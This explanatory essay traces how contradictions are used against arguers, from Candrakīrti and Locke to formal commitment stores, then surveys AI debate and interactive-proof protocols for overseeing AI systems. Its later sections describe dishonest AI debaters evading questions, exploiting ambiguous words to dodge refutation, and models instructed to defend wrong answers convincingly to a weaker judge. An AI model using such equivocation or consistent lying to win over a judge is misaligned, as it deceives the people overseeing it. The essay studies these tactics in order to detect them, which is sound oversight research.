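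This is a good reply to proofs. A proof starts from premises that the opponent accepts and derives a conclusion. If he accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, he is inconsistent, but he has already shown that he can live with that. He might also accept the conclusion and keep his original thesis, as a dialetheist might. The proof doesn't make him give up the thesis in either case.

It is less convincing as a claim about everything one could say to him. Nora might ignore the conflict between her three claims and still change her mind about the promise when Tom shows her the message she sent to the host. Perhaps Bhāviveka hoped that a familiar example would have a similar effect. But it is hard to think of similar evidence that would settle whether anything arises at all.

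Candrakīrti also had his own reasons for avoiding formal proofs. The logician Dignāga's rules of debate required both sides to accept the subject of a proof and the reason given for it. Yoshimizu (2013), in *Reasoning-for-others in Candrakīrti’s Madhyamaka thought*, explains that Candrakīrti couldn't meet this condition because he didn't think the things the Sāṃkhya discussed were real in the way the Sāṃkhya supposed. He therefore used only reductios and inferences from what the opponent alone accepted. He also held that whoever makes a claim should prove it, so it was up to the Sāṃkhya to prove that things arise from themselves.

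Candrakīrti's reading of Nāgārjuna's denials also answers the charge that the argument backfired. Some denials suggest an alternative. For example, saying that fat Devadatta doesn't eat during the day suggests that he eats at night. Candrakīrti said that Nāgārjuna's denials weren't of this kind. Nāgārjuna put forward no rival account of how things arise, so his opponent could not catch him contradicting one.

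### Arguing from concessions

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke described a similar way of arguing, which is to press someone with the consequences of his own principles or concessions. He called it *argumentum ad hominem*, a term people now use for personal attacks. Locke didn't think it established the truth, because Tom can show that Nora is wrong without being right himself.

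An argument from concessions requires both sides to agree on what the speaker has conceded. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed giving each speaker a commitment store, a list of the statements that others can hold the speaker to. A statement goes on the list when the speaker asserts or concedes it and comes off when the speaker retracts it.

A list of someone's claims can be inconsistent, so there must also be a rule for when it is. Suppose the host keeps a list of Nora's claims and announces the rule before she and Tom start. If Tom points out a conflict in the list, Nora must withdraw enough claims to remove it, or she loses.

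| What happens | Nora's record afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nora announces that she need not go to the dinner. | need not go |
| Tom asks about promises, and she says that people must keep every one. | need not go; keep every promise |
| He asks whether she promised to come, and she admits it. | need not go; keep every promise; promised |
| He asks whether it follows that she must go, and she agrees. | need not go; keep every promise; promised; must go |
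| He points out the conflict, and she says that it doesn't bother her. | no change |

At this point the host rules that Nora has lost. The ruling doesn't depend on whether she feels embarrassed or believed anything she said. Callicles couldn't escape under this rule either, because an insincere "yes" goes on the record like any other.

Formal systems of dialogue can produce the same result without a special rule about conflicts. In the systems that *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies* discusses, Tom would defend a thesis by using what Nora has conceded. To attack a denial, he asserts what it denies. Nora has conceded "I need not go", which denies that she must go, so he asserts that she must. She can't challenge this, because she has conceded it too. She has no move left and loses, even if Tom's thesis is false and unrelated to her concessions. *Confrontational Manoeuvring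 By Pointing Out A Pragmatic Inconsistency* (2006) states more generally that in dialogues matching classical or constructive logic, the defender of a thesis can always win if the other side's concessions are inconsistent. The rules modelled on minimal logic, described earlier, don't guarantee this.

The defender's own beliefs don't have to be consistent. Tom claims only that Nora's concessions commit her to his thesis. He may privately think that promises never bind anybody and still use her principle against her.

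### When may a speaker take something back?

Nora could have resolved the contradiction by withdrawing "I need not go", but then Tom would have won the point they were arguing about. Withdrawing only "I must go" wouldn't have been enough, because the principle and the promise still imply it. If she had also withdrawn the principle, she could have stayed at home, but she couldn't have used it to hold Tom to Monday's drive to the airport.

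The rules have to allow some retractions. Nora may have misheard a question, or remembered halfway through that she had said only that she would try to come. Without retractions, she would be wise to concede nothing, which would leave Tom nothing to argue from. But if she could retract anything at any time, she could drop each claim as soon as Tom used it and never lose.

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe discuss this difficulty in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) and don't think a single rule suits every conversation. In what they call permissive persuasion dialogue, speakers may usually withdraw a concession, but a speaker must resolve a conflict between her stated commitments if the other side points it out. In rigorous persuasion dialogue, speakers can't withdraw their concessions, and the exchange soon shows whether a thesis follows from them. The permissive kind suits people who are still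 working out what they think, and the rigorous kind is more useful for settling one narrow point.

Walton and Krabbe also recognize commitments that a speaker has never stated and may not know she has. These are harder to give up, because a person can say she has dropped a principle and keep relying on it. Nora might withdraw her claim about promises on Friday but still be outraged on Monday when Tom doesn't arrive with the car.

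### The Tortoise's notebook

Tom found an explicit contradiction in Nora's record only because she agreed that she must go. The Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue would not have agreed. He grants Achilles premise A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and premise B, that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He also grants every further premise, but never the conclusion Z, that those two sides are equal to each other. Achilles writes each new concession in a notebook, and is still writing when the narrator comes back months later.

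The notebook is a commitment store, and its contents are consistent. The Tortoise declines to accept Z but never denies it, so a rule about conflicts in the record would never apply to him. To make him lose, the host would need a further rule requiring anyone who concedes the premises of an obvious step to accept its conclusion or withdraw a premise.

The host can apply this rule without the Tortoise's help, and she doesn't have to write it in the notebook first. So the Tortoise can't stop her by accepting the rule and declining to apply it, as he did with the others, though that would stop Achilles, who needs the Tortoise to draw the conclusion himself.

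Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made a more general argument in his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. Minds are physical systems, and if one system accepts an argument's conclusion, there could be another that receives the same argument and responds differently. So no argument would persuade every possible mind. He imagines creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep reasoning in a way that has never worked, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their standards is a reason to continue.

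Yudkowsky's conclusion is compatible with Davidson's view that a mind needs some coherence. It only requires that each argument fail to persuade at least one mind, and that mind may be reasonable about everything else.

Carroll's and Yudkowsky's examples concern only whether Tom can persuade Nora. If the argument persuades the host, the host can still rule that Nora has lost.

### What the listeners do

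Most arguments have no written record or announced rules, so the consequences of a contradiction depend on how listeners judge it. *Confrontational Manoeuvring By Pointing Out A Pragmatic Inconsistency* considers why an arguer would care about consistency if, as in those formal dialogues, an inconsistency doesn't directly harm the side defending a thesis.

The most obvious reason a contradiction can count against an arguer is that arguers often ask people to take their word for something. If Nora tells the host that she is ill, and Tom remembers her saying an hour ago that she felt fine, the host may suspect that she is lying or confused. Either would give the host less reason to trust her word. This doesn't affect an arguer who relies only on what the other side has already conceded, because nobody has to trust him. Tom's argument about the dinner, for example, would be just as good if he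 were known to be a liar.

An arguer may also want to criticize someone else later. The same person usually defends some claims and attacks others, and a position that helps her defend a claim may be useless when she has to hold others to it. Or she may want to keep having serious conversations. If people decide that she doesn't mean or can't follow what she says, they may stop arguing with her, as Candrakīrti did with madmen.

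Listeners also notice conflicts between what people say and what they do. A council in Lincolnshire objected to roadside memorials for victims of traffic accidents because they distracted drivers. A critic called this hypocritical because the authorities were happy to put up signs that made money. The charge is fair only if the council has no good explanation for the difference. An action doesn't commit someone to a claim as directly as a statement does, because people can explain what they did. A man who seems to have hit someone can say that it was a friendly slap on the back, or that he lost his temper and shouldn't have done it. Similarly, if Nora goes to the dinner after all, she hasn't admitted that she had to, since she may have gone because she was hungry.

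These reasons don't make Nora respect consistency, and they matter to her only if she wants people to believe her, accept her criticisms or keep talking to her. Even if she wants none of this, the host can act on Tom's argument by no longer inviting her or by giving her chair to someone else. The host will do so only if she notices the contradiction and cares about it, and Yudkowsky's argument applies to hosts too. If the host doesn't care either, Tom can't make Nora lose by proving his point again.

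## How is a contradiction used against a debater in AI debate?

In AI debate, the judge takes the place of Nora's host. The debaters may have far more to say than the judge can read, and a contradiction doesn't hurt a debater if the judge never reaches it or can't follow it. The rules therefore have to narrow the dispute to something the judge can check.

### Narrowing the dispute

Irving and colleagues illustrate the basic game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater gives up because no further statement seems likely to change the judge's mind. Neither debater may switch to a new answer. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have lost, because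 she would have admitted that Alaska wasn't the best choice.

The debaters follow one line of argument rather than going through everything relevant to the holiday, and each makes the reply that the other will find hardest to answer. If both do this well, the result is also evidence about the lines they didn't follow, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is stronger from one game between them. A debater needs to find only one flaw in the other side's argument, even if the rest is sound.

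Consistency matters more in another of their examples, about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are nine primes from 1 to 20. (There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.) She has to split the range in two and say how many primes each part contains. Bob picks the part he thinks she is lying about, she splits that, and so on.

| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two parts | Part that Bob disputes |
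|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 5 up to 10, and 4 above | 1 to 10 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 3 up to 5, and 2 above | 6 to 10 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 up to 8, and 1 above | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 9 is prime, and 10 is not | 9 |

If Alice had given the true counts in the first round, four and four, they would have contradicted her total of nine. To stay consistent, she has to put the extra prime in one of the two parts, and Bob can see which. Eventually she has to say that 9 is prime. Until then the judge has only added pairs of small numbers, and now has to notice that 9 is three times three. The method also works for much larger ranges, since 30 rounds of halving can narrow a billion numbers down to one.

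The threat of contradiction stops Alice from lying only about the total, which the judge couldn't check. But her counts agree with one another at every level, so she loses because of a fact about the number 9, not because she contradicted herself.

### Which questions can a debate settle?

Irving and colleagues also asked how hard a question a debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. For a question 100 symbols long, the cube is a million steps. An exponential number of steps, such as 2^100, is about 10^30, which is more than any computer could ever carry out.

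On its own, such a judge can answer only questions that it can solve itself. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. With two debaters who take a polynomial number of turns, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is one of them, because even if the computer has to go through 2^100 numbers, it only has to remember which number it has reached and how many primes it has found. Working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is another.

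The proof is short because any problem in PSPACE can be restated as a question about a game: does Alice have a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second move such that, and so on, until the judge's final check comes out in her favour? The debaters play that game, so Alice can win whatever Bob does if the answer is yes, and Bob can win whatever Alice does if it is no.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a bad move. Irving and his co-authors present it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which ranks several methods of supervising AI by complexity class, also stresses the assumption of best play. If we count only the problems whose solutions a polynomial-time human could verify, debate covers a smaller class.

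### The iceberg

A team at OpenAI tested debate with people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky physics problems, in which human experts stood in for advanced AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

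The first debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked, were far from reliable, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. For example, when one honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, the opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and added an unrelated question.

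So the team made the debaters break their arguments into a few short claims and argue about one disputed claim at a time, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. This should have forced the dishonest debaters to commit to definite positions, but they began to exploit ambiguous words instead.

In one problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. (Displacement is the volume of water that the iceberg pushes aside.) The argument has two steps, and "the iceberg" can mean two things:

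- If it means the ice together with the air inside, the displacement doesn't change, so the first step is false. But an increase really would make the water spill over.
- If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, because more of the ice is now under water. But the air no longer takes up any room there, so the water doesn't have to spill over.

The argument fails whether "the iceberg" means the ice alone or the ice and the air together. But the dishonest debater could use the first meaning when the honest debater challenged the first step, and switch to the second meaning when the honest debater challenged the second step. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the "motte and bailey" fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

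The honest debater could try to explain the trick, but each side had only 250 characters for an argument, and judges found such explanations hard to follow. The judge couldn't rule against anyone who was vague either, because at that length the honest debater had to be vague too. Aristotle's requirement that a refutation contradict the thesis in the same respect protects speakers from unfair refutations, but it also helps a dishonest debater escape a fair one when nobody can establish which respect the debater meant.

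### Asking a copy

Barnes and her colleagues' solution was cross-examination by copies, in which one debater puts questions to separate copies of the other:

1. The dishonest debater makes an argument that contains an unclear phrase.
2. The honest debater writes a question about the phrase, in at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of the dishonest debater answers. It is the debater as it was just after making the argument, so it doesn't know which step the honest debater is going to challenge.
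4. The honest debater can put the same question to several more copies, perhaps ten in all. They can't communicate, and none of them knows how the others answered.
5. The honest debater decides what to challenge in the light of the answers, and can quote them to the judge.

It is as if Tom could go back to when Nora said "I need not go" and ask her which day she meant, before she knew how he would use her answer. This is impossible with people but easy with a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that one can run the same model several times, or remove the earlier messages of the debate from its input.

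If the copies all give the same answer, the dishonest debater is in effect committed to one meaning, and the honest debater can attack whichever step is false on that meaning. If they give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. This works even if the dishonest debater doesn't care about being consistent, as long as the judge does.

The debater might also refuse to give a straight answer, for example by saying the question is badly framed. But a debater who won't say whether a claim is true can hardly use it later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal. Barnes and colleagues still think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat their method.

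In their own example, which again uses primes, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. When the other side objects, the dishonest debater claims that there are five up to 10. It gets five by adding two primes "between 5 and 10" to the three up to 5.

| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Primes in that range | "There are two primes between 5 and 10" | "The two counts together give the number of primes up to 10" |
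|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 5 and 7 | true | false, because it counts 5 twice |
| no | 7 | false | true |

Each claim is true on one reading, so the dishonest debater can avoid refutation as long as it can choose the reading after hearing the challenge. The honest debater therefore asks a copy to define the phrase using >, < and =. The copy answers that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater can now challenge the count, since 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the addition instead.

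In this debate, the dishonest debater kept to the answer the copy gave, because otherwise the honest debater could have quoted the copy against it. The judge therefore saw no contradiction and only had to decide how many primes there are from 6 to 10.

### Ten copies

Copies of an inconsistent debater may not contradict one another. Suppose the honest debater asks ten copies whether the range includes 5, and each answers "yes" or "no" at random. The probability that all ten give the same answer is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512, so the debater contradicts itself 99.8% of the time.

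An honest debater can also be inconsistent, because language models make mistakes and sometimes misread a question. If each of ten copies independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If the opponent asks 20 different questions, each to ten copies, it will find a contradiction in about 87% of debates.

This could be a serious problem under the 2019 rules. Barnes and her colleagues told the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it lied. They also let the questioner choose which answers to show, and a judge who sees one "yes" and one "no" can't tell whether the other eight copies were evenly split or all agreed.

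A judge who saw all ten answers could ignore a single odd one by counting a contradiction only if there were at least two answers on each side.

| How often a copy departs from the debater's usual answer | Chance that the ten answers are not all the same | Chance of at least two answers on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (answers at random) | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 26.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.4% |

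The stricter test almost never punishes a debater who departs from its usual answer 1% of the time, and it still catches nearly every debater who answers at random. But it is less likely to catch a debater who departs from its usual answer 10% of the time, and asking more copies would be a better way to do that.

Honest copies might disagree for reasons other than chance. In a discussion below the write-up, one reader worried that a debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the dispute that two copies of an honest opponent would probably answer differently, such as a more sophisticated version of the question about a tree falling in a forest. Another reader noted that answers can also differ without conflicting, as "dog" and "canine" do. Under these rules, the judge usually decides whether two answers are inconsistent and whether it matters.

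### Answers too big to write down

Copies also let a debate handle answers far too long for anyone to read. Suppose Alice says she can seat 2^100 guests at three enormous tables so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a table. A short rule determines who has quarrelled with whom. Her seating plan would have an entry for every guest, so she can't show it to the judge.

Bob, who thinks that no such plan exists, can question copies of Alice. He asks one copy where one guest sits and another copy where a second guest sits, and neither copy knows about the other question. If the copies always give the same table for each guest, their answers amount to a complete seating plan. If Bob is right, that plan must put two guests who have quarrelled at the same table, so he finds such a pair and shows the judge the two answers. If the copies disagree about a guest's table, he asks about that guest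 repeatedly until he has two conflicting answers.

Problems like this belong to a class called NEXP. Roughly, a problem is in NEXP if a "yes" answer always has a proof that one could check in exponential time, and the proof may be exponentially long. Alice's seating plan would be such a proof. Every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP. No known method solves every NEXP problem in a polynomial amount of memory, so computer scientists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

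Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination by copies raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also credit them with this result. The write-up illustrates the difference with a long computation whose intermediate states are too big to describe in full. If Alice describes a state halfway through only vaguely, her description may fit one version of what came before and another of what came after, though no single version fits both. Bob then can't tell which half to challenge. Once the copies have to answer questions about each detail of that state, he can find the half with the mistake and keep halving as in the original game.

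Bob can do this only if he knows, or can find out, what the copies would say about an exponential number of details. The write-up assumes he does, because the debaters are copies of the same system and each knows everything the other knows. A reader objected that each copy might concentrate on its own side of the argument and know little about the other's. The reply was that both debaters could be given access to the same internal calculations, as Irving and colleagues had already suggested, but it was uncertain whether this would work.

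Training is also a problem, because a debater may want to give answers that its opponent can't predict, but its own copies must be able to match them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing, so training might never reach a stable strategy.

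The practical evidence for the method is also limited. The team tested it mostly on themselves and reported that it seemed promising in several examples. Since they couldn't copy people, they had human debaters replay the debate when someone's answer to a question was surprising. They also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered in place of the copy, but they hadn't tried it.

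### Pointing at one step

Other protocols don't need the debater to contradict itself. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* introduces one with the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He included a few phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislature passed the laws without noticing them. If an AI system drafted a law, expert lawyers might have to check every line to be sure it hadn't done the same. They would have much less to check if a rival system, as good at drafting as Moses, pointed to the suspicious phrase.

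Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turn this idea into a protocol in three steps:

1. Alice carries out a task and writes down every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step, and whatever earlier entries it depends on, and checks it. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

Bob makes a step challenge. Suppose Alice's record contains the numbers 17 and 25, and a later line gives their sum as 43. Bob points to that line, and the judge adds the two numbers and gets 42. One could call this a contradiction between Alice's answer and her claim to have added correctly, but the judge doesn't need a second statement from her that conflicts with the first. If Bob had asked ten copies of Alice and they had all said 43, she would have been consistent and would still have lost.

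The judge can't check every claim this directly. For example, arithmetic can't settle what a debater meant by "between 5 and 10", and the only evidence is what the debater says about it. So challenging a step works well when the steps are clear, but copies of the debater are more useful when the debater can change what a step means.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their approach "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In the original game, an honest debater might have to search through every possible answer to win, which no real system could do. In the new protocol, an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

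The simplest version has perfect completeness and soundness, provided that the honest debater follows the protocol and the human judgements are correct. Perfect completeness means that the judge always accepts a true claim when Alice defends it honestly, and perfect soundness means that the judge never accepts a false claim, whatever Alice does.

People often disagree, however. For example, the task might be to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. Some experts will think a study is flawed while others don't, so Alice estimates what share of people would call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to her estimate.

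If Bob doesn't dispute it, the debaters have to decide at random whether to treat the study as flawed, with a 75% chance that they do. Neither can trust the other to make the draw, so each asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 add to 1.3, which becomes 0.3. They treat the study as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. If one of the numbers is random, so is the result, because the copy that chose the other number couldn't see it. The protocol uses these copies only to prevent cheating in the draw, and nobody checks whether their answers conflict.

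This version has weaker guarantees. A true claim wins at least 60% of the time if Alice defends it honestly, and a false one wins at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate improves these odds. If the honest side has a 60% chance in each of 101 independent debates, it will win most of them about 98% of the time. This version also requires a task where small errors in the estimates don't matter much. Such errors hardly affect an average of many people's opinions, but they can easily change whether the number who said "yes" is odd or even.

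### How little the judge has to read

A step challenge can also save the judge from reading most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits, or single yes-or-no facts, that a judge has to look up to decide correctly. They call the step challenge "cross-examination", as some other researchers do, but the debaters in their protocol don't question copies.

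Suppose the judge would have to do a long calculation after an ordinary debate to work out who has won. Alice does it instead, writing down the result of every elementary operation, and Bob names one operation he says is wrong. The judge reads which operation Bob named, the two inputs Alice used and the result she gave. If the calculation has a million operations, it takes 20 bits to name one of them, because 2^20 is just over a million. The two inputs and the result are one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in total, or 24 if the calculation is twice as long.

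In general, if the question is *n* bits long and the judge reads only O(log *n*) bits, a debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus an advice string of polynomial length that is the same for all questions of a given length. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read doesn't help much.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a question a million bits long, the judge would need to look up only about 20 bits, however hard the question was. That is roughly the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit. The number their method guarantees depends on how long the judge's calculation is. If its length grew with the square of the question's length, the judge would need about 43 bits. That is still very little to read, though a human judge would need some context to understand the bits.

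The result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty operation. A real debater may be sure that an argument is wrong but unable to name the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts.

The protocols differ in how much they depend on contradiction:

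| Protocol | What the opponent does | How the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Halving, from the 2018 proposal | Picks the part in which the lie must be | Checks that the parts agree with the whole, then checks one small fact directly |
| Cross-examination by copies | Gets the debater to fix its meaning, or shows conflicting answers | Checks one claim directly if the answers agree, or uses the contradiction if they don't |
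| Doubly-efficient debate | Names a wrong step or a wrong estimate | Checks the step directly, or asks a sample of people |
| The 2026 protocol | Names a wrong operation in the judge's own calculation | Checks the operation directly |

In another protocol, called prover-estimator debate, the debaters don't make counterarguments. It is meant for arguments that contain a mistake nobody can locate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether researchers could bring back counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, without losing the protocol's advantage on such arguments.

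## Must AI debaters care about consistency for debate to work?

A debater in any of these protocols may care as little about contradicting itself as Nora does. The protocols' designers mostly try to prove that a false claim will lose however its defender behaves, rather than try to make debaters care about consistency. If such a proof succeeds, it holds even when the defender is a dialetheist, a sophist or a program that answers at random.

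In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a powerful "prover" defends a claim and a weaker "verifier" decides whether to accept it. As in doubly-efficient debate, soundness must hold against *every* prover of a false claim, while completeness requires only that each true claim have *some* honest prover whom the verifier will accept.

Soundness therefore assumes nothing about the prover's motives, because motives only affect which strategy the prover chooses, and the definition covers every strategy. Completeness does assume that the prover is willing to defend a true claim. If Alice has a true claim but answers every question with a shrug, the judge may reject it even though the protocol is complete.

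### Why the defender's motives drop out

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim, and each time the judge checks something, she has at least a 10% chance of failing, whatever they have said so far. She then has at most a 90% chance of passing each check, even if she passed all the earlier ones, so the probability that she passes 29 in a row is at most 0.9^29, or about 4.7%.

The calculation doesn't depend on what Alice wants, and it doesn't require the checks to be independent. She can remember the earlier questions, change her story and learn what the judge tends to miss, as long as her chance of failing the next check never drops below 1/10. She can also contradict herself freely on points that no check covers.

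In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove a general version of this result for a person who questions a single AI system. In their main example, the system has written a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, then picks one at random, asks the system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If she picks the requirement that Lee's two sessions don't overlap, and Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails whatever the system says.

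With ten requirements, a faulty schedule fails each random check with probability at least 1/10. But the organizer would do better to check all ten, which takes less work than 29 random draws and leaves no doubt. In general, random draws from a list save work only if a false claim would break many of the requirements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organizer who has 100 requirements and does each check correctly 90% of the time would need more than 300 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%.

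Their other example uses a better check. Suppose the system claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C. The verifier adds up a random selection of the columns of C and compares the result with the sum that A and B give for the same columns. This takes much less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication. A wrong answer passes the check at most half the time, so it passes five such checks at most 1 time in 32.

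### What the proof assumes

The proof applies only to claims that are definitely true or false and that stay the same throughout the review. It also requires showing that a false claim has a known chance of failing each check. In the schedule example, that chance comes from drawing at random from a complete list. An ordinary conversation provides no such known chance, even if the questions are good. The proof also requires a bound on the person's own reliability that holds even when the system's answers are accurate but confusing.

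The guarantee also covers only one review at a time. If a system defends twenty false claims in separate reviews, and each has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the probability that at least one is accepted is 64%. A person who dreaded being refuted might stop after the first failure, but a system that doesn't mind can keep trying. So unless failing has some lasting consequence, the system's indifference may help it over many reviews, even though it doesn't help in any single one.

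Zhang and colleagues also ran conversations between two AI models without prescribed checks. They gave one model, Sonnet 4.6, the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. The smaller Haiku 4.5 questioned it and accepted the wrong answer 12 times (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), though a difference this small could be due to chance.

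Those figures are encouraging, but they cover only two ways of lying. In a separate test on harder questions, Sonnet gave its own answers without being told to deceive. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without a revision, but only 25.0% of its right ones. A protocol evidently needs more than questioning to be sound.

### Proofs without an opponent

Chen and colleagues also use a single prover, because they think debate assumes too much. It requires two AI systems of equal ability with the right incentives to debate, and at least one of them must be truthful.

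The tasks they consider depend on something outside the computation, such as human judgement or the contents of the web. They call this source an oracle, because the parties can ask it questions but can't inspect how it produces the answers. The verifier should need to consult it only a few times. Other researchers have shown that this is impossible for some tasks. For example, if the result depends on every one of a million answers being right, the verifier can't safely skip any of them.

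One way round the problem is to consider only robust tasks, in which the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one of the protocols for these tasks:

1. The prover does the whole task and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. She sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. She can't realistically change the record afterwards without the fingerprint ceasing to match.
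3. She proves, without sending the whole record, that the answers in it lead to the result she claims.
4. The verifier picks some entries at random, and she reveals them.
5. The verifier asks the oracle the same questions and compares the answers.

Suppose the result is still correct when up to 1% of the answers are wrong. If the prover has falsified more than 1% of them, a random sample of 200 answers will include at least one false one about 87% of the time or more. If she has falsified fewer, the result is correct anyway.

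The fingerprint has a similar purpose to questioning copies of a debater, since the prover has to settle her answers before she knows which ones the verifier will check. It does not make her value consistency. This version is sound only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one might find a different record with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues have other protocols that work against unlimited provers but require more work from the verifier.

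They also consider oracles whose answers follow a polynomial (a formula built from powers of a variable) of fairly low degree. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points. If the verifier compares the prover's false formula with the true one at a point chosen at random from a million, the chance that they agree is at most 1 in 10,000, so a single question to the oracle is almost always enough to expose the false formula.

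It is less clear how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues begin with a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But if five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, three false answers about one clause can change the result, so the task is guaranteed to tolerate only two errors in 5,000 answers. The protocol would then need about 5,000 random checks, which would save no work. The legislators who had to find Robert Moses's phrases faced the same problem, and a rival who pointed to the bad clause would have helped them much more than random checks.

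The verifier also has to know the procedure the prover should have followed. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that people don't know how to carry out, which include many of the tasks people would most want an AI system's help with. They also haven't tested their protocols in practice.

### What an honest defender needs

A judge who rejected every claim would be perfectly sound but useless. For a protocol to be useful, someone must also defend the true claims well enough for the judge to accept them, and this gets harder as more checks are added.

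Suppose an honest prover answers adequately 99% of the time, the judge never makes a mistake, and one failed check is enough for rejection.

| Number of checks | A false claim passes them all at most | A true claim passes them all at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% of the time | 90% of the time |
| 29 | 4.7% of the time | 75% of the time |
| 44 | 1.0% of the time | 64% of the time |

The left-hand guarantee holds for every prover, but the right-hand one holds only for a prover that actually gives adequate answers 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't make a system honest or extract what it knows. If nobody can show how often a system answers adequately, there is no useful guarantee that its true claims will be accepted.

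The honest prover doesn't have to care about consistency. If she is careful and answers every question truthfully, her answers can't contradict one another, at least on the classical view. Niko Kolodny thought that a person who follows the evidence has no further use for consistency, and a prover like that would do very well in a debate.

Completeness requires only that an honest strategy exist, and developers still have to get a system to use it. A writer who posts as bhauth objected, in an online discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that developers who could do that wouldn't need a debate, because they could just ask the system. Shah answered that a theorem about debate shows that an honest strategy does at least as well as any other under the rules. One can then hope that training a system to win will lead it to that strategy, even though nobody knew beforehand how to make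 it honest.

### Penalizing contradictions in training

Shah applied the same reasoning to cross-examination. If debaters lose points for inconsistent answers, he argued, those that answer honestly have an advantage, so we should expect training to encourage honesty.

Suppose a fluent liar would win 60% of its debates against an honest opponent. Now the judge hears answers from several copies of each debater and rules against any debater whose copies contradict each other. If this catches the liar in half of the debates it would have won, the liar wins only 30%. The honest debater wins the other 70%, as long as its own copies agree. If training strengthens whatever behaviour wins, it should now favour honesty.

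However, a liar whose copies all tell the same false story would still win 60%. The penalty favours honesty over careless lying, but over lying in general only if consistent lies are hard to produce or the judge can catch them another way.

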